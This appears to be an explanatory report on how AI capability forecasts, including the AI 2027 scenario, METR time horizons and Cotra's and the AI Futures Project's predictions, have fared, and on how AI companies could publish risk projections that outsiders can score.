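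Once AI systems reach the top score on a benchmark, their results can show that a forecaster was too cautious but not by how much. Someone who forecast 95% can be at most five points too low, even if AI is a year ahead of her schedule. Testers then write harder problems, so the old forecasts no longer refer to the test that everyone uses.

### Grading the "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the scenario behind Redwood Research's milestones. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess. In a later note, they explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year but that their medians were somewhat later, a distinction many readers had missed.

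AI 2027 is a story without forecast ranges, so nobody can compute its coverage. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead graded their scenario by pace, where 100% means events arrive on schedule and 50% means they take twice as long. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, exceeding the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, growing at less than half the predicted pace.

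The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Progress in the length of coding tasks was 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025, so progress on that measure looked behind schedule from the beginning.

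By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70% to 90%. But it had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-Bench Verified had been one of the slowest items. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from dropping those predictions.

The group called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In that section, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, which had not happened as far as the group could tell. The scenario was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, since the measured gap was about seven months. The largest error concerned public attention, which had barely changed as measured by the survey question the forecasters had chosen.

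Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, which leaves room for generosity, but they used the average that gave the harsher figure. They also published their list of predictions and verdicts, so readers can recalculate the result.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Many of these forecasts rely on one measure, METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for each. For each model it fits a curve of the chance of success against human time:

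P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains why the interval was so wide. Only 19 of METR's tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also guessed how long many of the long tasks would take a person instead of measuring it.

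The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR was this unsure about a model it had already tested, and a forecast for next year also has to include uncertainty about how fast horizons will grow.

The table below separates the two and gives each as a standard deviation of the logarithm of the horizon. The first column of numbers comes from METR's interval. The growth figures rest on the rough assumption that one standard deviation equals the gap between doubling every four months and doubling every 5.5 months, two rates that forecasters used this year.

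| Months after the measurement | Measurement | Growth | Combined | 95% range: multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 13 |

For most of a forecast's first year, the larger problem is uncertainty about how good today's models are. Better tests would narrow the forecast as much as a better theory of AI progress would.

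METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error that large would shift the date for reaching any given horizon by about five months.

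Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the early period may be extrapolating from unusually easy gains.

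The result also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with AI companies' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

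METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, after METR had added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecast of "the time horizon" means little unless it specifies the tasks and the success rate.

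### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. Her forecasts were somewhat too optimistic for most benchmarks and far too low for revenue. On January 14, 2026, she published forecasts for the end of 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, with 20th and 80th percentiles that form a 60% range.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
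|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon | 4.8 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

If she is well calibrated, two or three of the four outcomes should fall inside her ranges. The final figures will come after December. Within weeks she doubted the first forecast. On March 5 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her software forecast already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by year's end.

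Her range for the horizon was too narrow even compared with the uncertainty in METR's own measurements. Her 60% range of 15 to 40 hours for the best model of December implies a standard deviation of 0.58 on the logarithmic scale. A month after her forecast, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 alone, a model it had tested, had a standard deviation of 0.64.

If the horizon turns out to be 100 hours, the interval score will be 25 + 5 × 60 = 325, compared with 25 for an outcome inside her range. But she had described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to bound, though "probably around 40 hours" in reality. If METR can't measure the horizon in December, she could argue that the outcome fell on the edge of her range. A written rule for that case would have prevented the argument.

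She also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | August | 20% task | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
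| Logistics | Organize a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a game as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Math | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

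Cotra's forecast about a journal paper proved hard to score, although its test sounded clear. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. She judged the forecast "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the math. AI has proved more theorems since then, so only the writing is still in doubt.

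AI had managed three of the five likely tasks and one of the five unlikely ones, if the probable case and the paper count as done and the unclear and close cases do not. That gives a Brier score of 0.22. The score will fall to 0.10 if AI also manages the party and the short film by the end of December and nothing else changes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only 80% and 20% probabilities would expect a score of 0.16. With ten tasks, any of these scores could be due to luck.

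Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The scores alone wouldn't establish that, but AI had already done most of the tasks she had given an 80% chance, with more than four months to go. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI, so they probably overstate progress on messier work.

She gave a 10% chance that AI could run almost all AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that it would outdo the top human expert in every field. If neither happens, those forecasts will look good, but so would forecasts of 1%. It would take many such forecasts to show whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

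### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates more publicly than any other group. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than its old model had. The forecasters' own estimates changed less because they had never fully trusted the old model, which had predicted a similar milestone in December 2028, while Eli Lifland's own median was 2030. Since the new model's release, the forecasters' medians have moved steadily earlier.

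| Published | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move. New models had kept to METR's faster recent trend, so the forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter doubling time is based on data, but the lower requirement is a judgment, and it alone shortens the wait by about one and a half doublings.

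By August the forecasters had added a method that doesn't need time horizons. It takes how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 times for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so the method forecasts an automated coder in May 2028. A current speed-up of 1.2 times would move the forecast to May 2029. A current speed-up of 2 times with a doubling time of 3.6 months, roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, would move it to November 2027.

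*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives 80% ranges. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three ranges are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government or industry slowdown would leave them untested.

In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. That November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and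 colleagues, 2026) translates this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI.

The forecasters shortened their timelines in response to the miss. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone beyond the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

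The outcome they scored themselves against is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's share between about 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, the August model might not have missed by much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

One of the new dates, February 2027, comes from keeping only the old model's runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up. This is the weakest of the forecasters' methods, because those runs are the model's extreme cases and the forecasters don't yet know why the model failed. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

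Others think the revision goes too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that automated research would quickly produce AI that outdoes experts in every field. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also says many forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, given what the companies were already saying. The revisions toward earlier dates since December fit his complaint but are too few to prove it.

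Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a view closer to the AI Futures Project's. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

These forecasts will be hard to score even after 2027 ends, because the milestones describe what would happen if a company fired its engineers or researchers, and no company is likely to try that. Anyone scoring them will have to infer the answer from staff surveys and company data, much as METR did at Anthropic.

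## How an AI company could publish projections that can be scored

Some AI companies have already agreed to forecast when their models will become more dangerous. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to make such forecasts, but they don't have to publish them or check them against what happened.

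### What the European code requires

A company that signs must write a safety framework that sorts each major risk, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack, into tiers. For each risk, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution. The company can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies, and it must explain its reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties.

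The Code doesn't require a probability for a time range, so "in six to 24 months" would comply, but nobody could score it. The Code also refers to when a company can "reasonably foresee" such a model, and one company might read that phrase as a 10% chance and another as a 50% chance.

The public may never see the estimates. Each company gives its full framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, within five business days of approving it. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. It can also remove commercial secrets. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers each for hacking, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, but gives no dates. California has also required companies to publish a framework since January 2026, but Anthropic's account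 of that law doesn't mention forecasts.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, is more precise than the Code because it has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a company passes its current tier. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that forecasting was also a main topic at the third meeting of the Code's signatories. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises a review of the Code at least every two years, so the AI Office could add percentiles and a publication rule by mid-2027. But signatories can withdraw at any time, which limits how much the office can demand.

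### A format that outsiders could score

Other institutions have already tried most of what a scorable forecast needs. An AI company could borrow seven practices from their successes and failures.

1. Write the resolution criteria first, and name an outside judge. OpenAI defined its research intern only on the day it announced that it had built one. METR's example framework defines a hacking tier as solving, half the time, challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, which an outsider could test. OpenAI's top hacking tier involves exploiting unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, so a judge would have to decide how many that is. The criteria should also cover a model too capable for the test to measure, a case that Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecast left open.
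2. Publish the same percentiles every time. The US COVID-19 hub asked every team for the same 23. The 10th, 50th and 90th would do for a company, because Bracher and colleagues note that the weighted interval score is proper for any non-negative weights on the ranges. Fixed percentiles would also stop a company from switching between "expect" and "could".
3. State the assumptions, and add a forecast that doesn't depend on them. The Bank of England and the US energy agency could both attribute misses to their assumptions. Suppose a company sees a 50% chance of reaching a tier by 2028 if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 20% chance of a slowdown. Its unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.
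4. Print a simple baseline beside the forecast, such as an extrapolation of the company's own trend with a band based on past deviations from it. The energy agency's central projections lost to a forecast of no change for 10 of 18 quantities, which readers learned only because outside researchers made the comparison.
5. Keep every version in a public archive, with its date and the reason for each change. The COVID-19 hub did this, and the Code already requires version numbers and a changelog for safety frameworks. Readers who wanted to know how OpenAI's March 2028 goal had changed had to compare old articles.
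6. Forecast six months ahead as well as several years ahead. Hurricane forecasters see their results within days, while a forecast for 2030 gives one result in 2030.
7. Let an outsider score the record on a fixed schedule. The Bank of England's staff left the fan charts out of their 2026 review. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator, which rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the company, would suit a scorer too. With e-values, which Grob and colleagues used on inflation forecasts, the scorer could check after every result without raising the risk of a false alarm.

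Anthropic could add most of this to documents it already produces. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular Risk Reports, outside reviewers and rules for redaction, and has a changelog going back to 2023. Samadi (2026) writes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that the reports cover Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and come out every three to six months. If each report included a page of percentiles, Anthropic would publish two to four forecasts a year for every quantity covered.

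AI companies already use outside forecasts in private. In an online exchange titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed AI companies' decisions on their scaling policies but can't share many details.

### Scoring a six-month forecast

Suppose a company tracks the length of the software tasks that its best model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The figure today is 20 hours. The company publishes a forecast for six months from now, with a 10th percentile of 60 hours, a median of 80 and a 90th percentile of 120. The baseline assumes that the figure keeps doubling every four months, which gives a median of 57 hours. Based on past deviations from that trend, the baseline's 10th and 90th percentiles are 28 and 113 hours.

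Since the measure grows by doubling, the scorer counts in doublings from today's 20 hours. The company's percentiles become 1.58, 2 and 2.58, and the baseline's 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% range, so the interval score adds 10 for each doubling by which the result falls outside it. With one range and a median, the weighted interval score is

WIS = (0.5 × error of the median + 0.1 × interval score) / 1.5

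If the result is 45 hours, or 1.17 doublings, the company's median was 0.83 doublings too high and the bottom of its range was 0.415 too high. The company's interval score is 1 + 10 × 0.415, or 5.15, and its weighted score is (0.415 + 0.515)/1.5, or 0.62. The baseline gets a better (lower) weighted score of 0.24 because its range contained the result and its median was only 0.33 too high.

| Result | Company's score | Baseline's score |
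|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| 45 hours | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 90 hours | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 160 hours | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The company scores better than the baseline if the result is above about 63 hours. By publishing a higher and narrower range, it claimed to know that its next model would beat the trend, and it scores well only if that was true. If the result is 160 hours, both ranges miss, but the company's is closer.

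A company that forecast three such measures twice a year would have 30 results after five years. If the results were independent, a scorer would almost certainly notice 80% ranges with a true hit rate of 50%, but would usually miss ranges with a true hit rate of 70%. A single strong model would probably move all three measures at once, so the results would be correlated and the test would be weaker.

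The range also has to allow for measurement error. METR's 95% interval for a model it had already tested was far wider than this company's forecast range. A real company would need a larger set of long tasks or a wider range.

### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

A scorer doesn't have to wait until 2029 to start scoring a forecast centered on 2029. The company can state the chance that the event will have happened by the end of each year. If F(t) is that chance for year t, the chance that it happens in year t, provided it hasn't happened before, is

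h(t) = (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1))

In the made-up forecasts below, the company's 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and its median is the end of 2029. A skeptic expects the event much later.

| Year | Company: by year's end | Company: this year, if not before | Skeptic: by year's end | Skeptic: this year, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 30% | 22% | 6% | 4% |
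| 2029 | 50% | 29% | 12% | 6% |
| 2030 | 65% | 30% | 20% | 9% |

Each December, the scorer multiplies each forecaster's running product by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened that year. The logarithm of the product is the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the company's product is 0.90 × 0.78, or 0.70, and the skeptic's is 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.94. The skeptic leads by 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. If the event happens in 2029, the products become 0.20 and 0.06, and the company leads by more than 3 to 1. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the skeptic leads by 2.3 to 1.

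The forecaster who expects the latest date has the best score until the event happens. One who is certain it will never happen therefore leads every year until it does, and then their score drops to zero. The yearly questions all concern one event, so together they make up a single test. Forecasts for several risks and several companies would add more tests.

Outsiders already write such questions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would make a formal determination about ASL-4, its next safety level, by May 2027. FutureSearch put substantial weight on Anthropic issuing a Risk Report in time, so the question is partly about when the company will publish a document. A company should instead forecast when a model will pass a named test.

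### Checking revisions before the outcome

A public archive would also let readers check forecasts before the outcomes are known. A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now. Her probability today should therefore equal the average of those she might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is, and her revisions should not drift predictably up or down.

The US energy agency's forecasts for gas-fired power look bad by this standard. Each of the five editions after 2015 raised the projection for 2020. By 2018, two years before the outcome, a reader could have guessed that the next revision would also be upward.

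The direction of revisions can wrongly suggest bias when a forecast is about whether something will happen by a deadline. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 30% chance that AI would train its own successor in 2027. If he spreads that chance evenly over the year and nothing has happened by July, he should lower the chance for the rest of the year to 0.15/0.85, or 18%. He can expect to make that cut 85% of the time, but this isn't a flaw, because in the other 15% of cases his probability would jump to 100%, and the average is still 0.85 × 18% + 0.15 × 100%, or 30%. Similarly, the later dates that Dario Amodei has given for powerful AI don't prove that he was biased, because forecasts of events that haven't happened yet tend to move later.

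*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test of how much a probability moves. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster uses information correctly, her total movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty.

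Let p be today's probability and q the next one, which equals p on average. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q² minus p². This equals the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). When these falls are added up over all the revisions, the intermediate uncertainties cancel. Uncertainty is zero once the question settles, so the squared revisions should add up to the initial uncertainty on average, which is p(1 − p) with p as the first probability.

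Suppose a company puts the chance of reaching a tier by some date at 30%, then 60%, then 30% again. The company hasn't reached the tier by that date, so the chance falls to zero. The forecast has changed by 0.3 three times, so its movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.09, or 0.27. A good forecaster who starts at 30% moves 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on average. The company's forecast moved 29% more than that.

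A single path is weak evidence, because good forecasters also produce paths like this one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster starts at 30%, and the first piece of news moves her forecast to 0% or 60% with equal probability. From 60%, the next piece moves it to 30% or 90% with equal probability, and then the question resolves.

| Her probabilities | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
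| 30%, 0% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 30%, 60%, 90%, 100% | 22.5% | 0.19 |
| 30%, 60%, 30%, 0% | 17.5% | 0.27 |
| 30%, 60%, 30%, 100% | 7.5% | 0.67 |
| 30%, 60%, 90%, 0% | 2.5% | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.21 |

She moves by 0.27 or more 27.5% of the time, and never by exactly 0.21. An average movement of 0.27 would start to look unlikely to be chance after about 40 separate questions like this one.

The test also works on questions that haven't been settled. If a company's forecast goes from 30% to 60% and back, it has moved by 0.18 (the sum of the squared changes), but the company is exactly as uncertain as when it started. If that happened across dozens of its forecasts, the company would probably be overreacting to news. The test can't replace scoring, because a company that never revised its forecasts would pass until its questions were settled.

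*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. An AI company gets a steady stream of small test results and occasionally a much stronger model. If it revises its projections too much after the small results and too little after the stronger model, the total revision may look about right. A scorer should therefore test revisions in quiet months separately from those in months with a major new model.

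### Objections

Companies will object that forecasts reveal their plans. A rival who reads that the median for June is 80 hours learns that a strong model is probably on its way. But a company could file its six-month forecast with the AI Office or its scorer and publish it at the end of that period, when rivals would gain much less from it. On the first day, it could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a number. The company would have to register only one forecast for each period, because otherwise it could seal several and reveal the best. A sealed forecast can still be scored, but it doesn't warn anyone in the meantime, and warning people is the main reason to forecast a danger threshold.

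A company's lawyers will worry that investors could sue over a forecast that turns out wrong. But a company that publishes an 80% range makes clear to investors that the result should fall outside it one time in five, whereas a bare "we expect" gives no odds. In Europe, signatories can give the AI Office information about future developments on the understanding that it may change. US legal protection for forecasts still doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a company about to go public, as Anthropic is, has good reason to publish nothing until afterward. Investors might also go to court over a difference between the published range and one in an internal email.

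A more serious worry is that published forecasts could speed up a race. If one company forecasts that it will pass a dangerous tier within nine months, its rivals may hurry. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers pressing ahead because a competitor has deployed a possibly unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company might be tempted to invoke one in response to a rival's forecast, before the rival has deployed the system.

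Companies already announce early dates without odds, however, and a record of scores would give them a reason to stop exaggerating. They could also publish a joint forecast, which the Code allows them to use for their own estimates. A forecast such as "There is a 60% chance that at least one of us will pass this tier within a year" would warn governments without showing which company is ahead. Joint forecasting would require rivals to share sensitive information, perhaps through a neutral party, and might raise antitrust questions. Nobody has measured whether forecasts speed up the race, so a company's fear that they do can't be refuted.

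A forecast can also become a target. Managers who have promised 80 hours may train a model on tasks like those in the test, or hold back a better model until the next period. To counter this, the scorer can use tasks the company has never seen and measure its best internal model, whether or not it is on sale. If results stay close to the median, the company may be steering toward its own forecast, much as a central bank steers toward its inflation target. Steering away from a dangerous tier would be welcome, but a company could also appear to stay below one by testing less thoroughly, and an outsider would need access to the model to tell the difference.

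Finally, a company could publish ranges so wide that they never miss, but the interval score penalizes width. In the six-month example, if the company had published a median of 100 hours and a range of 10 to 1,000, a result of 90 hours would give it a score of 0.49, worse than the baseline's 0.36, even though its median was far closer. For distant dates, the penalty takes much longer to appear. A company that puts its 10th percentile in 2027 and its 90th in 2050 may be avoiding a miss or may honestly not know, and a scorer could wait years for evidence either way. Its six-month forecasts would give an earlier hint, because a company that habitually publishes overly wide ranges would keep scoring worse than a simple trend line.
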